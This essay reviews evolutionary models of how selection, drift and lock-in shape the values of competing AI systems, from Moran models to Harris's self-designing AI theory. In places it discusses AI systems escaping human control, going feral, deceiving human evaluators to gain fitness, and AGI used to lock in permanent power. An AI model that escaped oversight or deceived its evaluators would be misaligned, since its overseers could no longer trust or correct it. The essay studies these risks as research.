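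Boudry and Friederich object on different grounds. They think only blind selection reliably produces selfishness, whereas people currently decide which AI systems to build, release and discard. Dog breeders have selected many breeds for meekness and obedience, although breeding meets Lewontin's conditions just as evolution in the wild does. Competition between companies need not change this. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become safer because passengers and regulators demand safety.

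Boudry and Friederich call AI systems domesticated as long as humans control their reproduction. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since an army could breed them for lethality. AI systems would become feral if they began to copy themselves and compete for computing power without supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be gravely dangerous.

Deliberate selection weakens the case for neutrality for some traits, because a breeder can make s as large as he likes. If he lets only the tamest tenth of his animals reproduce, he can change their temperament even in a small herd. Chance still affects the traits he ignores, and it can affect them more when he selects intensely for others.

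Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of an AI system, keeps the one with the best test score and builds the next generation from it. Suppose a certain value varies among the versions and has a correlation of 0.1 with the score. The best of 100 scores is typically 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so selection shifts the value by about 0.25 standard deviations in the same direction each generation. Chance shifts it by about one standard deviation in either direction. If each generation varies as much as the last, the effect of selection exceeds that of chance only after about 16 generations. A value with no correlation to the score would change entirely at random. If the world had only a few developers, these random shifts would average out less than if it had many.

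Other researchers doubt that humans could keep control of AI reproduction. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. According to a summary of the paper by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they warn that imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that help AI systems escape it. Bacteria evolved resistance to antibiotics in the same way.

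They also see a flaw in the comparison with domestic animals. Breeders selected animals for traits such as milk yield that did not affect human control, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may make the systems better at deceiving people and escaping.

The ability to escape could therefore have a very large s even when few agents exist. A dominant agent that runs millions of copies would be their breeder, and a copy that evaded the agent's control could multiply while the others could not. Müller and colleagues recommend that humans keep complete, centralised control of AI reproduction. Very few people would then choose which values spread, and whatever they did not select for would be exposed to the kind of accident in the example of the 100 versions.

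Boudry has since replied to them in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), arguing that evolution need not make AI systems selfish, since the result depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thinks they overstate how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective protection against serious harm.

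This dispute is partly about timing, and neither side gives a number that would settle it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios useful but want measurable thresholds for when an AI deployment has become able to evolve. Natural measures would be the number of competing copies and how much their success differs, since together these determine whether selection or chance prevails.

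### How large could the differences be?

With five agents, the neutral zone is wide, but some values might have effects well outside it. The clearest examples are values that restrain growth. Suppose an agent that reinvests everything grows by 5 per cent a year, while one that spends a fifth of its gains on protecting wilderness grows by 4 per cent. With yearly volatility of 5 per cent, the difference in growth outweighs luck after 25 years, and after 300 years the second agent would typically be a twentieth of the size of the first.

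Other values might have almost no effect on growth. Boudry and Friederich mention, but do not pursue, a separate argument about AI risk called instrumental convergence. According to this argument, self-preservation and the accumulation of resources help with nearly any goal, so agents with very different goals may behave alike. For example, two patient agents might both plan to spend nothing for a thousand years, after which one will fund art and the other science. Until then they would invest and defend themselves in the same way. Because s is close to zero, the difference in their values would be neutral whether there were five agents or a million.

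Whether selection can act on a value depends partly on how soon the agent acts on it. Concern for people alive today requires spending now, while a wish about the distant future may not. Selection among growing agents would tend to leave such wishes unaffected and to act against concern for living people, unless spending on those people also made them more productive or loyal.

Decisive contests can magnify small differences in strength. Suppose a fight between two agents decides each replacement, and the odds of winning equal the ratio of their strengths raised to a power m. An agent that is 1 per cent stronger wins 50.2 per cent of the time when m = 1, but 73 per cent of the time (odds of 2.7 to 1) when m = 100. If a value gives its holders that extra strength and m = 100, the Moran formula gives a value held by one of five agents a 63 per cent chance of eventually spreading to all of them,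 compared with 20 per cent for a neutral value.

However, the agent that is stronger on average does not always win a winner-take-all contest. Suppose the stronger side on the day always wins, but luck typically changes the ratio of their strengths by 5 per cent. An agent that is 1 per cent stronger on average then wins only 58 per cent of the time, and a single holder's chance of spreading its value to all five agents falls to 34 per cent. Temporary luck can therefore have permanent results, as it can when one growing agent absorbs another.

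### When no agent falls

Selection and drift both act only when agents are replaced. In a Moran model with five agents, none of which has an advantage, it takes 16 replacements on average before all five get their values from the same original agent. If agents last 200 years on average, one is replaced about every 40 years, and this takes about 640 years. If they last 10,000 years, it takes about 32,000 years.

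If the agents kept fixed shares of resources and could never be displaced, the mix of values would change only if the agents changed their own values. Calling those values neutral would be misleading, because neutral variants spread or disappear by chance, whereas here neither chance nor selection would alter the mix. Robin Hanson makes a related complaint about human cultures, which he thinks now die out too rarely for selection to work.

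Chance could still have a large effect at the founding. Suppose a thousand agents compete, a tenth of them hold a certain value, and five of the thousand come to dominate for reasons unrelated to that value. There is a 59 per cent chance that none of the five holds it. A value held by one agent in a hundred would be lost 95 per cent of the time. Without later turnover, this single round of sampling could matter more than any subsequent drift.

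Boudry and Friederich give a reason to expect weak selection after such a founding. They point out that intelligence has been taking over from natural selection. People in rich countries have few children and rarely die young, and breeders control the evolution of livestock. They speculate that superintelligent AI systems would plan their own development rather than submit to blind competition. If so, they might also try to prevent their own replacement. But they would have to succeed against equally capable rivals, and planning their own development would not guarantee that they survive a war.

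Values can also spread without one agent replacing another. Boudry and Friederich stress that companies borrow ideas from competitors, which biologists would call horizontal transmission. If a state drops its values and adopts another's, the number of agents holding each set of values changes just as it would if a successor had replaced that state, so the Moran formula still applies. Here s measures how persuasive or attractive a value is, which may have little to do with how well its holders grow or fight.

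### Competition among many AIs

Millidge contrasts AI monotheism, in which one AI system gains all power, with AI polytheism, in which many systems compete, perhaps trillions of them. Under polytheism, Ne could be enormous, and even very small differences in values would then affect success.

Many writers fear that intense competition will eliminate every value except the drive to multiply. Millidge thinks they underrate what competition can produce. Plankton compete severely in a fairly uniform ocean but have not collapsed into a single species. He argues that human kindness and friendship evolved because groups that cooperated beat individuals who did not, and that anger evolved partly to punish those who cheat.

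Millidge's view of slack applies directly to a world with few rivals. Slack is a surplus that lets an agent depart from the most competitive behaviour and still survive. Millidge argues that slack mostly produces drift, rather than protecting human values as many people hope. Because most changes lead away from good designs, he expects the results to be strange and not even what we value. On this view, weak selection among a few secure agents would be dangerous, because cooperative values might decay along with the pressure that produced them.

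That conclusion depends on two assumptions: that past competition produced the values, as Millidge believes, and that agents cannot deliberately preserve them. An AI system could keep an exact record of its original values, which no animal can do. His argument also requires competition that meets several conditions for cooperative values to evolve, including roughly equal power, repeated dealings that agents remember, gains from trade and good communication. A single dominant AI would fail the first condition, but five equally strong agents could meet them all.

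Five agents could therefore have good reasons to cooperate, but selection among them would be too weak to create cooperative values reliably. They would have to start with those values, learn them or adopt them for strategic reasons. Millidge notes that language models already understand human values well from their training text, so evolution would not have to start from nothing.

He also expects weaker agents to band together against a leader, because an agent stronger than any single rival may still be weaker than all of them combined. Like other advantages that shrink as a type spreads, this can preserve a mixture of types in a large population but is much less effective in a small one.

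Suppose two of five agents hold one value and three hold another, and whichever value is in the minority has a 50 per cent advantage. In the Moran model, one value still spreads to all five after about 16 replacements on average, compared with about 12 if neither has an advantage. With so few agents, a few chance replacements can eliminate the minority value despite its advantage.

### Harris's model of self-designing AIs

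Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives a mathematical account of selection among AI systems that design their own successors. Each program m designs a successor n with probability Q(n, m), and humans allot an amount of computing f(m) to the successors of program m. This allotment is the program's fitness. If y(m) is the amount of program m in the present generation, the amount of program n in the next is

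y(n) = sum over all m of Q(n, m) × f(m) × y(m)

Dividing by the total gives each program's share. Harris assumes that programs never return to an earlier design, so all possible programs form an endlessly branching tree. This differs from DNA, in which a mutation can reverse an earlier one.

Fitness need not rise in this model. If every program designs one successor slightly worse than itself, fitness falls forever, because there is nothing better to select. Short-term success can also mislead, because long-run success depends on how well a program's whole line of descendants does, and a very fit program may design poor successors.

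Harris then adds a condition called η-locking. Every program must have at least a fixed chance η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only makes further copies of itself. A locked line with fitness f multiplies by f each generation, so the fittest locked lines eventually outgrow the rest. If fitness has an upper limit, Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest value that any line can reach, and that nearly all programs end up close to it.

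A weaker condition requires only that each program has a chance η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. Average fitness may then fluctuate forever, but its long-run geometric mean stays above η times the highest reachable value. If fitness has no upper limit, large numbers of programs with very low fitness can keep reappearing, even with locking.

These results leave out genetic drift because Harris's equations follow expected shares rather than a finite number of programs. His model therefore behaves like a population with an infinite Ne, in which selection acts on any difference, however small. Suppose a locked design with a 0.1 per cent advantage starts with a fifth of all resources. Under Harris's equations, it is certain to prevail over an otherwise equal locked rival, and its share passes 99 per cent after about 6,000 generations. In the Moran model with five agents, one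 agent with the same advantage has a 20.04 per cent chance of taking over.

Using expected shares also makes unlikely discoveries certain. If the best design lies at the end of ten steps, each with a probability of 1 per cent, its expected share on arrival is about one part in 10²⁰. If it is also twice as fit as everything else, then in the equations it catches up with its rivals about 66 generations later. But in a world that runs a few thousand programs, almost certainly nobody would ever have built it. The theorem about the highest reachable fitness is therefore a poor guide to what a small population would find.

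The lack of drift matters for one of Harris's main conclusions. Suppose an AI system's fitness is the sum of two independently inherited contributions, one from real ability and one from deceiving its human evaluators. With locking and limited fitness, both contributions rise to their highest reachable values, however small the reward for deception. Harris suggests judging AI systems by objective tests instead of human opinion. This would remove the reward for deceiving evaluators, but systems might still find ways to cheat on the tests.

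In a finite population, a small enough reward for deception would make no difference. If deception raised a system's success by 1 per cent, selection would barely favour it among five independent lines but would strongly favour it among a million copies. Harris's warning therefore applies best where many versions compete for human approval, and less well to a few dominant systems unless the reward for deception is large.

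Harris describes the model as extremely simplified. Its programs can't communicate, form coalitions, combine parts of their code or adjust their designs to what others are doing. In a world with few dominant agents, the agents would probably do all of these things.

### The missing model

No published model appears to apply the 1/Ne threshold to the values of dominant agents. Among studies of AI, Riis comes closest, with a formula for the effective population size of a body of text. But words are easy to count and copy exactly, whereas it is often unclear what counts as an individual, a copy or a death for states and AI systems.

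A researcher could start from Harris's equations, replace the expected shares with a fixed number of places, and fill each place in every generation by a random draw weighted by fitness. With locked designs, this is the Wright-Fisher model with selection. A design that started in one of five places with a 10 per cent advantage would take over about 28 per cent of the time. This is slightly higher than the Moran model's 24 per cent because drift is half as fast in the Wright-Fisher model.

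A realistic version would also need growth between replacements, competition among the units inside each agent, and shocks that affect all of those units at once. These additions would show whether chance acts mainly on whole agents or separately on their many units, which matters as much for neutrality as the number of agents.

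## Would values that selection ignores last?

Values that selection ignores would not necessarily last. Competition will not steadily eliminate them, but chance still can, and successors may inherit them in an altered form. Suppose five equally powerful AI systems start with five different sets of values, none of which gives an advantage. If the systems replace one another at random, four of the five sets will eventually disappear. Each set has a 20 per cent chance of being the survivor, and the surviving set lasts only if every successor copies it accurately.

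Protection from competition may also be temporary. If the five later split into a thousand rivals, for example by settling different star systems, selection could act on differences in values that were previously neutral.

### How fast variety disappears

Diversity, the chance that two different agents hold different values, starts at 1 when all five differ. If all five agents are replaced at the same time and each successor copies a randomly chosen predecessor, diversity falls by a fifth per generation on average, as heterozygosity would in a Wright-Fisher population of five. Half is gone in about three generations and nearly 90 per cent in ten. On average, only 3.4 of the original five sets of values remain after one generation.

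Agents may instead be replaced one at a time, as in the Moran model, with each successor copying a random survivor's values. Each replacement then makes one of the ten pairs of agents identical, so diversity falls by a tenth. Half the diversity is gone after six or seven replacements, which takes about 260 years if agents last 200 years on average.

Diversity would not shrink if every agent passed all its resources to a single heir with the same values, or if there were no turnover.

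New values can restore variety. If all five agents hand over together and each successor has a 10 per cent chance of adopting entirely new values, diversity settles at about 0.54. But a line of successors has only a 35 per cent chance of keeping its original values for ten generations. When agents replace one another at random, the changes that maintain variety also remove values that people may have wanted to keep.

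### When copying is biased

If selection is weak, any bias in how agents design their successors sets the direction of change. Suppose an AI system cares about wild animals, but its designers test successors only on tasks that have nothing to do with animals. Each redesign has a 2 per cent chance of removing the concern and a 0.2 per cent chance of restoring it. The chance that the concern is present after t redesigns is

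1/11 + (10/11) × 0.978^t

The chance that an agent has the concern is 39 per cent after 50 redesigns and 19 per cent after 100, and eventually approaches 9 per cent. Without selection, the expected share of agents with the concern is the same, whether there are five agents or a million. This kind of bias also explains why all eight language models in Liu and Han's experiment changed in nearly the same direction.

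Selection could offset the bias, but it would need to be very strong among five agents. In the Moran model with N agents, a value with relative fitness r is r^(N−1) times as likely to replace its rival as the rival is to replace it. If errors are rare, selection balances a tenfold bias when r^(N−1) = 10. This requires a fitness advantage of 78 per cent among five agents, but only 0.23 per cent among a thousand.

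Some values might lead their holders to block later changes to them, which is another source of bias. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), from the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill imagines people who can edit their own preferences. Someone might choose to obey a religious teacher and also choose to keep wanting to obey. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of adopting such a preference at each redesign, and no chance of abandoning it, has a 63 per cent chance of holding it after 100 redesigns. The preference would become common even if it gave no competitive advantage.

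### Checking successors against a fixed standard

Agents could preserve their values without help from selection by testing each successor before handing over power. Suppose each handover has a 1 per cent chance of altering a value. The value then has about a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving a thousand handovers. If tests catch and correct 99.9 per cent of the alterations, that chance rises to 99 per cent.

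The test should compare each successor with the original, not with its immediate predecessor. Suppose each handover introduces a random error of typically 0.3 units, and agents accept any successor within one unit of the version they compare it with. If that is the previous version, nearly every successor passes, and after 100 handovers the value has typically moved three units. Comparing with the original instead keeps the value within one unit of where it started.

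MacAskill describes how a dominant power might do this with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work. The power would train an AGI to uphold a constitution, give it the means to enforce that constitution, and store copies of the AGI in several places. The power could later reload the original to check whether newer versions still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

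He draws on *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), which argues that AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of values perfectly, and that institutions built on AGI could pursue those values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

Storing an original does not guarantee faithful copying. A neural network may have no separate component that contains its goals, so preserving the part labelled "goals" might not preserve its behaviour. The original also may not clearly settle questions that arise long after it was made. Changes that the tests cannot detect would still accumulate, and any bias among them would determine the direction of the overall change.

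### How far the comparison with DNA goes

Cells check their copying too, but the drift-barrier hypothesis is a misleading guide to how accurately agents could pass on their values. Among five agents that replace one another at random, the barrier would allow very poor copying, because selection would clearly favour a better method only if its advantage were at least roughly 20 per cent. An error in a neutral value does not affect an agent's competitive success, so selection would not favour accurate copying of that value at all.

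Agents can also care about accuracy because they want their values to last. They can protect one value more carefully than others, whereas a cell uses much the same machinery to copy all its genes. They can also keep the original and check later copies against it. A cell compares new DNA with the strand it has just copied, so an error that escapes repair becomes part of the template for later generations.

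The comparison does hold in one respect, because accurate copying can take extra resources, and competition may then favour agents that care less about accuracy.

### Will competition keep shaping values?

Writers on the long-term future disagree about whether competition will stop affecting which values prevail. This could happen if one AI system came to dominate and kept its goals as it improved itself, or if many AI systems learned to pass on their values exactly, which would preserve the initial mix. If copying remained imperfect, competition and chance would continue to change values indefinitely.

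The main argument for decoupling is that a patient agent can imitate its most competitive rivals now and spend its resources on what it values later. Joe Carlsmith, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, examines this idea, called the strategy-stealing assumption, in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025). It could fail, for example, because agents that don't mind value drift can avoid spending resources to prevent it. They could also adopt untested designs sooner and copy themselves without worrying that the copies might rebel.

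Competition might therefore favour copying that is good but not perfect. An agent that copied its values very poorly would have descendants unlike itself, while one that was very cautious about copying might fall behind faster rivals. Caution would probably be the greatest disadvantage when there were unclaimed resources, because whoever expanded fastest could take them. Having few agents would reduce this disadvantage, but mainly if sudden replacements, rather than differences in growth, decided which agents prevailed.

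The usual reply is that AI systems would soon learn to pass on their goals, leaving only a few rounds of selection. By the time an AI could design a better successor, it would be at least as good at AI design as the best human experts. It would also have a strong reason to test the successor, since the harm from a hostile one could far outweigh the effort of testing. On this view, AI systems would mostly need to learn how to preserve goals only once. Sceptics answer that the problem may get harder as the systems become more capable. An AI might easily check a mind much weaker than itself but struggle to check a more capable one, especially if each new design required new methods.

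The disagreement depends on whether copying improves faster than redesigns accumulate. Suppose the first redesign has a 5 per cent chance of altering a value. If that chance halves with each redesign, the value has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving any number of them. If it stays at 5 per cent, the value is more likely than not to have changed after 14 redesigns. Nobody has measured such rates for advanced AI systems, so confidence in either outcome seems premature.

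Carlsmith's most extreme example is a locust-like agent that wants only to grow and consume. It might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1 per cent faster. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for something else couldn't copy that strategy without giving up what it valued. It also couldn't easily negotiate a slower race, because the locust wants to burn the galaxy for its own sake.

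### Assadi on value erosion

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers what could stop competition from taking the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi uses farming as a historical example. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farming societies tended to win territorial conflicts. If a similar process made the future drastically worse than it could have been, that would be what the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe calls value erosion.

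Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent it:

- A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that people do not want.
- Independent states or other actors could agree to restrain themselves and enforce the agreement.
- Defence could become so much easier than attack that societies could safely ignore their competitors.

If competition is certain to prevail when there is no world government, no strong coordination and no strong defensive advantage, the probability of an unchosen future is at least the probability that all three are absent. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance of no world government, a 60 per cent chance of no strong coordination in that case, and a 50 per cent chance of no strong defensive advantage if both are missing. The probability of an unchosen future is then at least 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21 per cent. Assadi does not defend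 any particular estimate, but argues that anyone who dismisses an unchosen future must be very confident that at least one of the three will be present.

Because selection among a few agents can be weak, competition might not always prevail without these conditions. Small disadvantages might not matter, although one as large as the hunter-gatherers' probably would. But weak selection would not give people control of the future, because chance replacements could decide which values survived and lead to an outcome that almost nobody had chosen.

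Assadi also thinks that AGI might help people choose. AGI systems need not age or die, digital error correction could protect their records, and people might reset systems whose goals had changed. But a world government that used such tools could become an unusually stable tyranny. And if competition drives history, attempts to stop it may have little effect.

### Would digital minds still suffer cultural drift?

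Robin Hanson thinks more competition might repair cultural evolution. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he considers AI systems and emulations, which are computer simulations of human brains. Because people could copy these minds faster than the economy grows, he expects their wages to fall to subsistence level unless regulation prevents it. Poverty, disease and war could then destroy badly adapted cultures, as they did in the past. A commenter objects that disease, at least, should be easy to prevent in a virtual world.

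Hanson is less sure about variety. Cheap communication would push digital minds towards a single culture, but different groups might handle the transition from biological humans differently. He sees no reason for their norms to change much faster or slower than ours, relative to their pace of life. He worries that strict human control would stop digital minds from forming separate cultures, so that cultural drift would continue until they rebelled. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he thinks the most likely solution to the problem is the rapid growth of digital minds in a competitive economy.

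By Hanson's account, the remedy requires many cultures, not just many minds. If a billion digital minds belonged to five dominant agents and each agent enforced one culture, selection would have only five cultures to act on.

Stronger selection wouldn't preserve present values either. It would favour norms that helped cultures survive and grow, and remove others that people might want to keep. Hanson accepts much of this. He thinks people should let digital minds' values change about as much as human values would have changed without digital minds.

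### What lock-in would preserve

Both MacAskill and Finnveden et al. treat lock-in as a large fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the future will turn out, so a society can lock in its values even if its laws and technology keep changing. MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that one way to improve the long-term future, besides reducing existential risk, is to influence which values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in.

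Lock-in could preserve values while eliminating variety. One dominant power with a perfect record of its constitution might keep a single set of values indefinitely. Several powers could keep different values if each could copy its own and defence was strong enough to prevent conquest. MacAskill suggests that widespread space settlement might create such conditions. The initial division of star systems would then matter greatly. Giving them to whoever arrived first would favour the most powerful groups of the time, and auctioning them would favour the richest.

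Faithful copying could also preserve moral mistakes. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend partly on new generations that do not fully share their parents' views. If people could design their descendants' preferences, they might remove this source of change.

He argues that a government could gain permanent control without starting as a permanent institution. It might secure its power for ten years, use that time to secure another 20, then 40, and so on, a process he calls lock-in escape velocity. If each step had a 90 per cent chance of success, the government would have a 12 per cent chance of completing 20 steps, which would take about ten million years. To keep a good chance of survival beyond that, it would have to make later steps safer than earlier ones.

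In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson doubts that one power will gain such control, and he is sceptical of scenarios in which a single AI suddenly overtakes all others. He adds that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation for a very long time would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Before then, one set of values could still last far longer than any human institution has.
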